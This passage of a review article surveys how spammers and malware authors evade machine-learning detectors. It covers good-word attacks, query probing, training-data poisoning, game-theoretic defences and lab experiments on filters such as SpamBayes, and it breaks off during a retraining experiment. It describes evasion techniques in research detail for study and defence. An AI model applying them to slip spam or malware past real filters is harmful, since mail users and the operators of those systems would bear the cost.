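# Evasion of machine-learning spam and malware detectors: how attackers adapted and whether defenders kept pace

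## How learned spam and malware detectors work, and how they can be evaded

A spam filter sorts incoming e-mail into wanted and unwanted. A malware detector sorts files, looking for programs and documents that would harm the computer that opens them. The first filters used rules written by hand. In the late 1990s researchers began to replace these rules with machine learning, in which a program is given past messages or files labelled harmless or malicious and works out which properties go with which label. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, compared a learned filter with the 58 keyword patterns that came with Microsoft Outlook 2000, testing both on 1,099 personal messages. About 95% of the messages each one blocked were spam, but the learned filter caught 84% of all the spam, compared with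 53% for the patterns.

Spammers and malware writers changed their messages and files until the detectors passed them, and developers changed the detectors in turn. Most learning methods assume that new data will resemble the training data. An opponent can break that assumption on purpose, which Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, called the crux of the problem. The study of such attacks is now called adversarial machine learning. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace it to work on spam filters about a decade before 2014, the year many accounts give as its start. In 2014, researchers fooled image classifiers with changes too small to notice.

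### How a spam filter adds up its evidence

The simplest learned filter, and for years the most popular, is naive Bayes. It works on features, meaning measured properties of a message; here, whether a given word is present. From the labelled mail the program counts how often each word turns up in spam and how often in legitimate mail. The word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio between those two frequencies. It is positive for a word that is commoner in spam, negative for one that is commoner in legitimate mail, and close to zero for a word equally at home in both. The score of a message is then a sum, which Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write as

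log [ P(spam) / P(legit) ] + Σ log [ P(Xᵢ | spam) / P(Xᵢ | legit) ]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall, and each Xᵢ is one feature. The total is the log-odds that the message is spam, so zero means even odds and each one-point increase multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within each class of mail. They don't, but the filters work well anyway. Lowd and Meek also tested a maximum entropy filter (logistic regression), which sets its weights differently but also consists of a list of weights and a threshold. They trained both filters on half a million Hotmail messages, with just under 290,000 features.

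*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002), an essay that made the method popular among programmers, lists the word scores of a spam Graham had received. His filter left out the first term of the sum and used only the fifteen words whose scores were furthest from neutral. Seven of them indicated spam, including "madam", "promotion" and "republic", which each had a spam probability of 0.99, or +4.6 in natural log-odds. The other eight indicated a legitimate message, including "shortest" at −3.0 and "sorry" at −2.4. The seven scores add up to +21.5 and the eight to −19.3. The total is +2.2, or a spam probability of 0.9027, just above Graham's threshold of 0.9.

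Suppose the sender had added the word "describe", which had never occurred in any of Graham's 4,000 spams and which his filter scored at 0.01. It would have replaced "valuable", the weakest of the fifteen words, and lowered the total to −3.9, a spam probability of about 2%. Adding words typical of legitimate mail to lower the spam score is called a good word attack. An ordinary spam would have needed more than one such word, since Graham's more typical example had over fifteen words scored at 0.99.

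### From words to files

Malware detectors also compute a score from a file's features and compare it with a threshold that someone has chosen. A PDF is a set of linked objects such as pages, fonts and images, and sometimes small scripts, so a detector can count the objects of each type, record how they nest, and note whether a script starts when the document opens. A Windows program contains sections of code and data, a header that describes its layout, and usually a list of the system functions it calls. Developers represent all of this as numbers, along with the file's readable text and the frequencies of short byte sequences. The model is often a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, which can weigh features in combination instead of simply adding up their weights.

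Static analysis examines a file without running it. It is quick and safe, but a malware author can compress or encrypt the code so that little of it is readable until the program starts. Dynamic analysis runs the file on an isolated machine and judges it by what it does, such as which files it overwrites and which addresses it contacts. Behaviour is harder to disguise than a file's contents, since the harmful act has to happen at some point. But running every file takes time and machines, and an author can write malware that stays idle when it detects a test environment.

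### Why false positives limit how strict a detector can be

A detector makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless item and a false negative when it lets a malicious one through. Lowering the threshold makes the detector catch more spam but also block more real mail.

The right threshold for blocking a message depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Androutsopoulos and colleagues let λ stand for the number of missed spams that do as much harm as one lost legitimate message. The filter should then block a message only when the probability that it is spam exceeds λ/(1+λ). Setting λ at 9 gives 0.9, the threshold Graham used. For a filter that deletes blocked mail unread, they set λ at 999. Of the messages their naive Bayes filter blocked at that setting, 98.8% were spam, yet the user would have been better off with no filter. The filter missed roughly 255 of 481 spams and blocked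 about three legitimate messages. If each missed spam counts as 1 and each lost legitimate message as 999, the filter's errors add up to about 3,250, compared with 481 for deleting all the spam by hand.

In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham gave the same reason why an earlier learned filter, published in 1998, had found so few users. It caught 92% of spam, but its false positive rate was 1.16%. A middle category helps a little. SpamBayes, an open-source filter, scores each message from 0 to 1 and marks those between 0.15 and 0.9 as "unsure". But the user has to read those, and Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, consider too much "unsure" mail almost as troublesome as outright errors.

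False positives are an even bigger problem in malware detection, because nearly all files are harmless. If 1,000 files in a million are malicious, a detector with a 1% false positive rate raises about 10,000 false alarms and at most 1,000 true ones. A false alarm about a system file can also stop a computer from working. This helps attackers, because a malicious file only has to look less suspicious than the oddest legitimate files the defender is unwilling to block.

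### Evasion and poisoning

Researchers at Berkeley classified attacks on learning systems along three axes, which Barreno sets out with examples. The first is influence. A "causative" attack, commonly called poisoning, puts chosen examples into the training data so that the detector learns something wrong, while an "exploratory" attack leaves the training alone and targets the finished detector. The second axis is the type of damage. Attacks on "integrity" get malicious items through, and attacks on "availability" get legitimate items blocked. The third is specificity, which ranges from an attack on one particular item to an indiscriminate one.

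The axes are independent, so there are eight combinations. An evasion attack, in which someone changes a malicious message or file so that an already trained detector passes it, is an exploratory attack on integrity. It is targeted if a virus author needs one particular program to get past the detector, and indiscriminate if any of a hundred programs would do. Attackers can also try to make a detector block legitimate traffic or mail. For example, an attacker can send hostile traffic that appears to come from an innocent machine, so that the detector cuts that machine off. A company bidding for a contract can also poison a customer's spam filter so that it blocks rival bids. Nelson and colleagues tested this scenario on SpamBayes, where control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make the whole filter useless.

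Retraining, the most obvious response to evasion, also exposes a detector to poisoning. A detector that retrains every week on the mail it receives learns partly from messages that spammers wrote, which gives a patient attacker a way to manipulate the training data.

### What the attacker knows

Attackers vary widely in how much they know about a detector. A spammer may know nothing about the filter and guess which words look legitimate. A better-informed one knows the features, perhaps from published code, but not the weights. Someone who also has the training data, or mail much like it, can train a copy of the filter and attack the copy. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls full knowledge of the system "white-box", minimal or no knowledge "black-box", and anything between them "gray-box". Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it in experiments to measure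 the worst case.

An attacker who cannot see inside a detector may still be able to use a query attack, which means submitting test items and learning from the detector's answers. If the detector returns a score, the attacker can see at once whether each small change helped, but working from verdicts alone is harder. Lowd and Meek start by finding a message so close to the boundary that a single word changes the verdict, then use it to test other words. Their attackers needed about a fifth as many added words to get half of the blocked spam past a filter when they could query it as when they could not. NIST reports that recent query attacks across machine learning typically need fewer than a thousand queries. An attacker who can make only a few queries can train a substitute model and look for items that fool it, since these often fool the original too.

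Defenders can limit what attackers learn about a detector. Barreno suggests keeping the choice of features secret and cutting off feedback, as mail systems do when they suppress bounce messages and remote images that would show a spammer which messages had arrived. Graham wanted each user to train a personal filter, so that a message tuned to pass one filter would have no special advantage against another. Defenders can't keep everything secret, though, because a spammer can open an account with the mail provider and a malware author can buy the antivirus product.

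### Why a changed file must still work

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a detector scores, from the problem space, which contains the real messages and files. A fixed procedure φ converts each real object z into its numbers, x = φ(z), but for software there is generally no procedure for the reverse. An attacker may therefore calculate that a file with certain numbers would pass, but fail to find a working program that has them. Pasting in harmless code to change one feature also brings in everything else in that code, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

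They list four constraints on a real attack:

- The attacker can make only certain edits. Adding to a program is often safe where removing is not.
- The file must keep its function. No general method can decide whether two programs behave alike, so in practice the attacker runs tests.
- The result should look plausible to a human analyst.
- The change has to survive any cleaning that happens before the detector scores the file, such as the removal of unused code.

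Spam is more forgiving, since almost any text makes a valid message, but the reader must still understand the offer and want to click.

An attack that exists only in feature space exposes a weakness in the detector but doesn't show that anyone can build a file with those features. Pierazzi and colleagues noted that of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the preceding six years, roughly 40 dealt with malware, and many of those worked only in feature space. The constraints also help defenders, because if the malicious function depends on some property of the file, called a conserved feature, the attacker cannot remove that property without breaking the attack.

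### Retraining or modelling the attacker

Did defenders keep pace by refitting their detectors on new examples, or did they have to model what attackers want, what they can change, and how much effort and money those changes take? If they needed such a model, was it part of the classifier or its training procedure, or was it in the work of the people working with the detector? Defences can be ranked in four steps by how fully they account for the attacker.

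1. Refit on caught examples. This is narrow retraining: new labelled items go in, with no representation of who made them or why. Graham was hopeful about such filters because "they evolve with the spam", and Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that frequent retraining blunted good word attacks. It also copes with concept drift, the change in data over time that happens whether or not the detector caused it. But somebody has to catch and label the new examples first.
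2. Train on simulated attacks. In adversarial training, the developer runs an artificial attacker against the detector and adds the altered items, correctly labelled, to the training data. The model of the attacker sits in the training procedure, and the protection depends on how good the simulation is. NIST ranks it among the more promising defences, but it is expensive and usually costs some accuracy on ordinary data.
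3. Restrict the detector to evidence that is costly to change. Developers can build on conserved features, or use a monotone classifier, in which adding content can never make an item look less malicious. Here people decide what an attacker can cheaply alter, and their judgement shapes the features or the form of the classifier.
4. Act on the attacker's goals and business. Spam brought in at best 15 responses per million messages by Graham's figures, against 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue, and it paid only because sending cost next to nothing. A defender who lowers the return or raises the cost can make the attack not worth mounting, even if the classifier stays as it was.

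A defender can combine these steps. Graham liked statistical filtering partly because it spared him having to "get into the mind of the spammer", and he designed his filter to learn from every message a user deleted as spam. Later in the same essay, though, he considered spammers' response rates, and he hoped to win by making spam unprofitable.

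## Theory: models of a filter and an attacker who adapts to it

Whether a defender needs a model of the attacker is partly a mathematical question. Suppose a spammer can work out how a filter scores messages and changes each one just enough to pass. How badly the filter does if it learns only from past mail, and how much it gains by anticipating the changes, depend on what each side knows about the other, who moves first, and whether they meet once or many times. Most of the theory since 2004 favours anticipating the attacker, but one theorem, about how companies should spend their security budgets, supports the opposite conclusion.

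### A game with two sets of costs

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, set up spam filtering as a game. One player, Classifier, labels messages. The other, Adversary, may change a spam message x into some other message A(x) before Classifier sees it, but cannot touch legitimate mail. Each player tries to maximise an average payoff:

Adversary: Σ P(x, y) · [ u_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

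Classifier: Σ P(x, y) · [ u_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ Vᵢ ]

The outer sums run over all messages x and their true classes y, weighted by how often each occurs. C(A(x)) is the label the filter gives the message after any changes. The spammer gains u_A when a spam passes and loses W for making the changes. The filter's owner gains u_C from a correct label, loses from a wrong one, and loses Vᵢ for measuring feature i, though Vᵢ is close to zero for e-mail.

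The game is not zero-sum. A spammer earns nothing when the filter blocks a legitimate message, and the filter's owner doesn't gain what the spammer spends on disguising spam. The cost term also gives the spammer a reason to stop altering a message once the changes cost more than delivery is worth, for instance because the message no longer sells anything.

Game theorists normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve by changing alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists if every change either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. But computing it requires knowing the exact probability of every possible message, and in more general games the search is infeasible because even five yes/no features allow 32 messages and over four billion filters. Equilibrium analysis also assumes that the opponent plays perfectly.

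So they analysed a sequence of moves instead. The defender trains a naive Bayes filter as if nobody tampered with the mail, the spammer finds the best disguise against that filter, and the defender then builds a new filter that allows for the disguise. The analysis relies on strong assumptions. Each side knows all the other's costs and payoffs, and the spammer also knows the trained filter in full but doesn't expect the defender to change it. The defender assumes that the spammer always picks the best disguise and that nobody tampered with the original training mail.

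### The cheapest disguise

Because naive Bayes adds up word weights, a disguise works like a shopping list. Call the amount by which a spam exceeds the threshold its gap. Each possible change i lowers the score by gᵢ and costs the spammer cᵢ. The spammer has to choose which changes to make (δᵢ = 1) and which to leave out (δᵢ = 0):

minimise Σ cᵢδᵢ, subject to Σ gᵢδᵢ ≥ gap

This integer program is hard to solve in the worst case because it contains the knapsack problem. But if the spammer rounds the scores to a fixed grid, they can solve it quickly using a table of partial solutions. The spammer sends the disguised message if the lowest cost of disguising it is less than the value of delivery, and otherwise sends the original.

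In an example with invented numbers, a spam message scores 3.0 above the threshold, getting it delivered is worth 4.5 units to the spammer, and there are three words the spammer could add.

| Word | Reduction in score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "meeting" | 2.0 | 2 |
| "linguistics" | 3.1 | 4 |
| "regards" | 0.8 | 1 |

"Meeting" lowers the score most per unit of cost and "regards" comes second, but together they lower it by only 2.8. A spammer who added words in that order would end up adding all three, at a total cost of 7. "Linguistics" is enough by itself and costs 4. Since 4 is less than 4.5, the spammer adds only that word, and the message scores 0.1 below the threshold.

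Suppose the filter's owner lowers the threshold by 0.2, which widens the gap to 3.2. No single word is now enough to close it, and the lowest-cost combination, "linguistics" with "regards", has a cost of 5. The disguise is no longer worth its cost, so the spammer sends the original message and the filter blocks it. The break-even point is a gap of 3.1. The owner could get the same result without changing the filter by reducing the value of delivery to below 4.

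### The filter's reply

The filter receives only the finished message x′, not the original. The new filter of Dalvi and colleagues therefore adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with A(x) = x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have left it alone. In the example, a message containing "linguistics" scores 0.1 below the threshold, so the plain filter passes it. Without that word, it would score 3.0 above the threshold, and the spammer's easiest disguise would be to add the word. If "linguistics" occurs in one spam in 500, the version without the word is 499 times as common in spam as the version with it, and adding the two probabilities multiplies the spam probability of x′ by 500. The score rises by ln 500, or 6.2, to 6.1 above the threshold. A message far below the threshold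 keeps its old score, because it would have passed without the word and a spammer would have had no reason to add it.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams sent to a linguistics mailing list. Their simulated spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totaling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. They treated blocking one legitimate message as being as bad as missing ten spams.

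| What the spammer did | Spams missed by the plain filter | Spams missed by the attacker-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Added up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Added up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replaced up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words, they defeated the plain filter completely, and the attacker-aware filter recovered the whole loss. When the spammer substituted synonyms, the attacker-aware filter recovered about three-quarters of the loss. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages than the plain filter. When the spammer added words, it blocked none and the plain filter blocked two.

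That last result comes from the formula's assumption that no spammer sends an obvious spam when an easy disguise is available. The filter therefore assigns a spam probability of zero to any obvious-looking message that the sender could easily have disguised but didn't, and lets it through. This rescues a few legitimate messages that look like spam, but it would also let through spam that the sender didn't bother to disguise. The experiment didn't expose this weakness because its spammer behaved exactly as the filter's designers had modelled.

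### Why the repeated game does not settle

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the contest for many rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes copy of the current filter on its verdicts, then disguised the original spam to get past the copy. The attacker-aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the contest never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values.

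The cycle comes from the good words, which the filter counts as signs of legitimate mail. In one round, the spammer adds the words that the filter weights most heavily toward legitimate mail. The next filter is trained on that round's mail, where those words are common in spam, so it stops counting them as signs of legitimate mail and the spammer switches to others. Once the old words are gone from the spam, the filter after that counts them as signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer goes back to them.

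The authors argued that a learner built for concept drift would not solve this, because such learners allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier. Spammers change their mail because of the filter, so every update to the filter prompts another change. Ordinary drift mattered much less in their tests. When they trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on another mail collection, the results were only slightly worse than when they trained on that second collection.

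### An attacker who has to experiment

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how far an attacker can make up for missing knowledge by querying the filter. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, can submit any other message, and learns only whether the filter blocks it. The attacker tries to find a message that passes and is nearly as good for the attacker as any that could pass, which takes much less information than reconstructing the whole filter.

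Against a linear filter whose features can take any value, an attacker can get as close as they like to the disguise with the lowest penalty, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. This is possible because that disguise changes just one feature, the one with the largest weight relative to the penalty for changing it. The attacker finds this feature by adjusting each one in turn until the filter's verdict changes.

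Words that are either present or absent are harder, because the attacker can't change them by degrees. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can still find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that every change counts equally. The attacker starts from the message that passes and works back towards the spam, undoing changes or replacing two with one as long as the filter still passes the result. If the disguise had more than twice the minimum number of changes, at least one more such reduction would be possible.

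They tested this on the two filters they had trained on Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attacker's median disguise against naive Bayes changed 23 words and took about 261,000 queries. Against the maximum entropy filter, it changed 10 words and took 119,000 queries. Using a list of 1,000 common words instead cut the queries to about 25,000 for naive Bayes and 10,000 for maximum entropy, but raised the number of words changed to 34 and 12. In every setting, the median disguise changed at most 17% more words than the smallest disguise that would have worked, and the worst changed 50% more. The search failed at the outset in 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, because swapping words between the two starting messages never isolated a word that changed the filter's verdict.

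Keeping the weights secret therefore slows evasion but doesn't prevent it. Ten thousand test messages are still a lot to send through one account unnoticed, though Lowd and Meek's good word experiments needed far fewer. Retraining the filter might also make what the attacker has learned useless, but Lowd and Meek left that question open.

### Simultaneous moves and moving first

Much of the other early theory assumed the worst case, in which the attacker does whatever hurts the filter most. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) instead gave each side its own cost function. A spammer wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of a provider's goal of catching spam without losing real mail, so a filter built for the worst case may be more defensive than it needs to be.

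In this game, the learner picks the filter's weights while the sender picks an altered version of the training messages, and neither sees the other's choice. The learner tries to minimize classification errors on the altered messages plus a penalty for large weights. The sender tries to minimize how strongly the messages score as spam plus a penalty for moving them away from their original form. ρ_L is the strength of the learner's penalty, and ρ_S is the strength of the sender's, so a high ρ_S means a large penalty for disguising messages.

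At least one Nash equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions, such as smooth convex losses and a convex, bounded set of choices for each side. Uniqueness is harder to guarantee, but without it, two players who aim for different equilibria can both end up arbitrarily badly off. The 2009 paper included a theorem on uniqueness, but Christian Kanzow found a flaw in its proof. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) replaced it with a new result, which requires the two loss functions to have the same curvature and the two penalties to be strong enough in combination. In the logistic version of the game, with all messages weighted equally, it is enough that ρ_L × ρ_S is at least 1. To meet this condition, the learner must penalize large weights more strongly when senders face a smaller penalty for disguising their mail.

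Brückner and colleagues trained filters on older mail from four collections and tested them on later mail in order of arrival. The game-based version of a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, did significantly better than the ordinary version in 65 comparisons and significantly worse in 2. The advantage nearly vanished on a collection that covered only a few months, and it shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 3,200 messages. The game-based version also took up to 150 times as long to train. Large mail providers have far more than 3,200 messages, so they may gain little from this method.

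A filter designed to anticipate an attacker also performs worse than an ordinary one if no attacker appears. In a simulation on one provider's mail, filters were scored by the F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that is spam. Against senders who changed nothing, the ordinary logistic filter scored 0.957 and the game-based one 0.924. Against senders who played the equilibrium strategy, the scores were 0.912 and 0.925.

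They had a more basic difficulty setting ρ_S. Its value made almost no difference to results on the most recent training mail, but it did matter for later mail. They could not work out from past messages how much a disguise cost the senders, so they picked a fixed value.

In his doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games*, Brückner (2012) also analysed the case in which the filter moves first and the sender sees it before replying. This is closer to the position of a provider whose filter anyone can test. The learner chooses the weights that minimise its loss after the sender makes the reply that is best for the sender. A worst-case filter would instead guard against every possible reply, including those that make no sense for a spammer.

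The result is a two-level optimisation problem, with the sender's problem nested inside the learner's. Such problems are hard to solve even when everything in them is linear. Brückner made this one manageable by penalising the sender for the squared distance each message moves. The sender's best reply then moves each message along the direction of the filter's weights, so one number per message describes the reply. In his spam tests, the filters from both games beat the existing methods in most cases. In 2026 researchers applied a similar two-level model to malware detectors.

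### Retraining against a modelled attacker

Solving these games directly takes special algorithms, some of which work only for very small problems. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, showed that ordinary retraining can achieve much of the same result if a simulated attacker supplies the examples. Their method, which works with any learning algorithm, repeats adversarial training, each time adding the attacker's disguised version of every spam message in the training set. It stops when the attacker produces nothing new, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in their experiments.

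When the loop stops, the filter's training loss is guaranteed to be at least as large as the loss the simulated attacker could cause on the same messages. This is because the training set then contains the attacker's best reply to the final filter for every spam message, and the training loss counts all of those replies along with everything else. By reducing the training loss, the developer therefore lowers an upper limit on the damage.

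Li and colleagues note that this guarantee no longer holds if the developer removes or reweights old disguises, for instance to restore the original balance of spam and legitimate mail. The filter in the oscillating game learned each round from that round's mail alone, so words it had stopped counting as signs of legitimate mail could become useful to the spammer again.

The guarantee also requires the simulated attacker to be at least as good as the real one. The best disguise is often too hard to find exactly, so a real attacker may find a better one than the simulation did. With 30 features, the retraining loop performed nearly as well as a method that solves the game directly but can't handle many more features. With 2,000 word-frequency features from a collection of Enron e-mails, the retrained filters performed almost equally well however small the attacker's penalty for disguise. On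 unaltered images of handwritten digits, the second data set, retraining did not significantly reduce accuracy.

They also tested the framework on data from an earlier experiment, in which people had edited ten spam and phishing messages to get them past a filter. These people were much less successful than the simulated attacker, and the authors concluded that automated attacks probably overstate the risk in many settings. Retraining a filter against a model of how people edit helped it catch more of the messages the participants had submitted. In one test, the defender wrongly assumed an exponential cost function when the attacker's was squared distance, and this did little harm to the defence. That was a fairly mild error, though, since both functions rise with distance from the original message.

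### When reacting is nearly as good as planning

All of these defences require someone to specify what the attacker wants and how burdensome each change would be. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proved that a defender can sometimes do without this information. The paper is about how a company's head of security should divide a budget, but its reactive defender closely resembles a filter that learns only from attacks it has seen.

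The model represents a company's systems as a network of steps an attacker can take, such as going from a web server to the database behind it. An attack is a path through the network, and it earns the attacker a reward at each point it reaches. In every round the defender divides a budget B among the steps, the attacker sees the division and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which path it was. Money spent on a step raises the attacker's cost of using it, in proportion to the amount spent and in inverse proportion to how exposed the step is. The defender never learns the rewards and doesn't know that a step exists until an attacker uses it.

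The reactive rule is to start with nothing and, after each attack, to multiply up the share of the budget that goes to the steps just used, at the expense of the others. The theorem compares this rule with the best fixed division of the budget that anyone could have chosen in advance, even with complete knowledge of the system. After T attacks on a network of E steps, the attacker's average profit per attack is higher under the reactive rule by at most

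B · √(ln E / 2T) + B · (ln E + m) / T

where m depends on how exposed the steps are and is at most 1 under the proof's scaling. With 100 steps and 1,000 attacks, the difference comes to about 5% of the budget, and it goes on shrinking towards zero. A second theorem gives the same kind of result for the attacker's return on each unit spent, but its guarantee starts later. To be sure of coming within 10% of the best fixed plan on 100 steps, the formula requires at least 47,000 attacks.

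An attacker who keeps using one path finds it increasingly well defended. An attacker who switches to an unused path meets no defense there the first time, but the defender then knows about the path. The defender puts no resources into paths that nobody takes. Because the fixed plan cannot adjust, the reactive defender only has to match the best single compromise over the whole period. It can't always do so exactly. If an attacker chooses at random between two paths, past attacks don't help predict the next one, and the best plan in hindsight always does slightly better.

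Reacting can even be better than planning if the planner is wrong about the attacker. Suppose 100 targets look the same but only one is worth anything. A planner who doesn't know which one has to spread the budget evenly, and the attacker's return is then 100 times what it would be against a well-informed defender. A reactive defender finds the valuable target by seeing where the attacks go, so it doesn't need an explicit model of the attacker's goals.

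Barth and colleagues give two main conditions. No single attack can be catastrophic, because the defender has to survive to learn from it, and the defender must be able to reallocate the budget without penalty. The defender must also be able to observe the attacks. They advise security managers to take all past attacks into account, giving older ones less weight, and to avoid overreacting to the most recent one.

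### Which assumptions fail for spam and malware

The condition that no attack is catastrophic holds for most spam, where a missed message wastes a few seconds of the reader's time. For malware, it depends on who is defending. A company that loses its files to one malicious program may not get another chance to defend itself, while an antivirus vendor with millions of customers can learn from the first infection and protect the rest.

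A bigger problem is that the model assumes the reactive defender sees the path of every attack, including the successful ones. A mail provider can study the spam it blocked, but it learns about the spam it missed only if users report it, and a malicious file that gets past a detector may go unnoticed for a long time. Defenders are therefore least likely to have examples of successful evasions, which are the most useful for retraining.

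The limit on a filter also differs in kind from the budget in the model of Barth and colleagues, where money spent on one step harms no bystanders. A filter is limited mainly by how much legitimate mail its owner is willing to lose. The owner can shift that allowance from one word to another in minutes, but a heavier penalty on a word harms everyone who uses it honestly, and a spammer can pick the words where that harm would be greatest.

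If a spammer can keep creating new paths by disguising every message differently, the theorem still holds but is worth little, because no fixed plan would do well either. But if all the disguises share a step that the attacker can't avoid, such as a link to the shop that takes the money, the reactive rule moves its budget to that step, since every attack uses it. For a classifier, this works only if the shared step is among the features it measures, because retraining can show that a recorded feature matters but can't add a missing one.

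Models that represent the attacker explicitly also have weaknesses. They require the attacker's costs, which Brückner and colleagues could not estimate from mail. They assume the attacker finds the best reply or something near it, but the people who edited the ten spam messages fell well short of that. They also work in feature space, so a change they calculate may not correspond to any working program. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no features violate one of their model's conditions, and they expect that ignoring this would make a filter somewhat too cautious.

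In all of these games, the classifier's features are fixed before the first move, but real spammers and malware authors look for changes that the features don't capture. Dalvi and colleagues expected that classifiers in such contests would always need regular human intervention, and suggested extending the game so that people could add new features in each round.

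## Laboratory attacks on spam filters

By 2004, filter authors and academic researchers were testing such attacks on working spam filters, and spammers were already trying some of them. Graham wrote in *So Far, So Good* that a spammer could get past a filter like his only by adding more innocent words or using fewer incriminating ones. Most early experiments tested adding words, which a program can do to any message without changing the sales pitch.

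### Adding words without feedback

The easiest attack is to add random dictionary words to a spam. Graham-Cumming tried this in 2004 on POPFile, an open-source filter he had created, and reported in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) that only 0.04% of the padded spams got through.

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, got mixed results the same year. They added between 10 and 400 words to one very short spam, making 1,000 versions at each length, and tested them on two open-source filters. CRM114 blocked every version. SpamBayes marked 978 of the 1,000 messages "unsure" when 100 random dictionary words were added, and passed 943 as legitimate when 100 common English words were added instead. Training SpamBayes on the original spam only reduced the 943 to 735.

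The SpamBayes developers doubted Wittel and Wu's results. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, objected that the test message had almost no headers, which filters rely on heavily, and that the training mail came from mixed collections. If the spam comes from one archive and the legitimate mail from another, a filter can learn to tell the archives apart rather than spam from legitimate mail. Meyer then reran the test, first on public collections and then on his own mail.

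| SpamBayes with 100 common words added | Blocked | Unsure | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, public mail | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| Original test, after training on the unpadded spam | 0 | 265 | 735 |
| Rerun, public mail | 0 | 219 | 781 |
| Rerun, the developer's own mail | 505 | 495 | 0 |

When trained on his own mail, the filter classified no version as legitimate at any length, though it marked many as "unsure". This result comes from one person's mailbox, but it fits Graham's argument for personal filters.

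In a larger test on the two filters they had trained on Hotmail messages, Lowd and Meek counted how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam past each filter. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam on average, because spammers had already padded so much mail with random words that such a word was more likely to come from spam than from a real message. Very common words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them to get half of the blocked spam through.

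Attackers could guess better by picking words that appear in an archive of recent spam but are far more common in ordinary English. They needed 112 words from a list based on Reuters news articles against naive Bayes. Against the maximum entropy filter, they needed 149 words from a list based on Usenet discussions but 735 from the Reuters list, so they had to match the list to the filter.

The filters in this study blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a rate Lowd and Meek chose partly because their volunteers had mislabelled some messages. In a brief test at 5%, the filters were easier to fool. A real provider has to block far less legitimate mail, so its filter would probably have been even easier to fool.

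### Testing words on the filter

An attacker who can see which messages arrive does much better. In the other half of his 2004 experiment, Graham-Cumming put a remote image in each spam so that he could detect when a message had got through and been opened. He used the results to train a second filter on the words he had added. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam past that user's filter. Blocking remote images stops the attack.

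There were easier ways to find words that one person's filter associated with legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming (2004) reported in *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list discussion, that about 40% of the uncommon words near his own address on the web were "pure ham", meaning his filter had found them only in legitimate mail. Another contributor had seen spammers reply to a person's public posts and quote the original text, which is full of words that person's filter associates with legitimate mail. He had seen this only very rarely, and he thought it cost far more than sending one message to millions of addresses.

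Lowd and Meek measured how much feedback from the filter helped attackers. One attacker used the first good words it found, and another kept testing until it had the best ones.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added (queries) | Maximum entropy: words added (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

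Against the maximum entropy filter, using the best words instead of the first ones found let the attacker add 11 fewer words to each message, but took about 65,000 more test messages. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought it would be reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spams delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

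The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, missing 31% fewer spams, but it was easier to beat with queries because it put a lot of weight on a few words. Its single best good word moved the median blocked spam 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

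### Retraining on the altered messages

Lowd and Meek then tested the simplest defence, retraining the filters on altered spam. They split 10,000 recent messages in half, added good words to the spam in one half, and retrained the filters on that half together with the original half-million messages. They copied the altered half up to 100 times to give it more weight. Then they altered the spam in the other half in the same way and counted how much of it the filters blocked.

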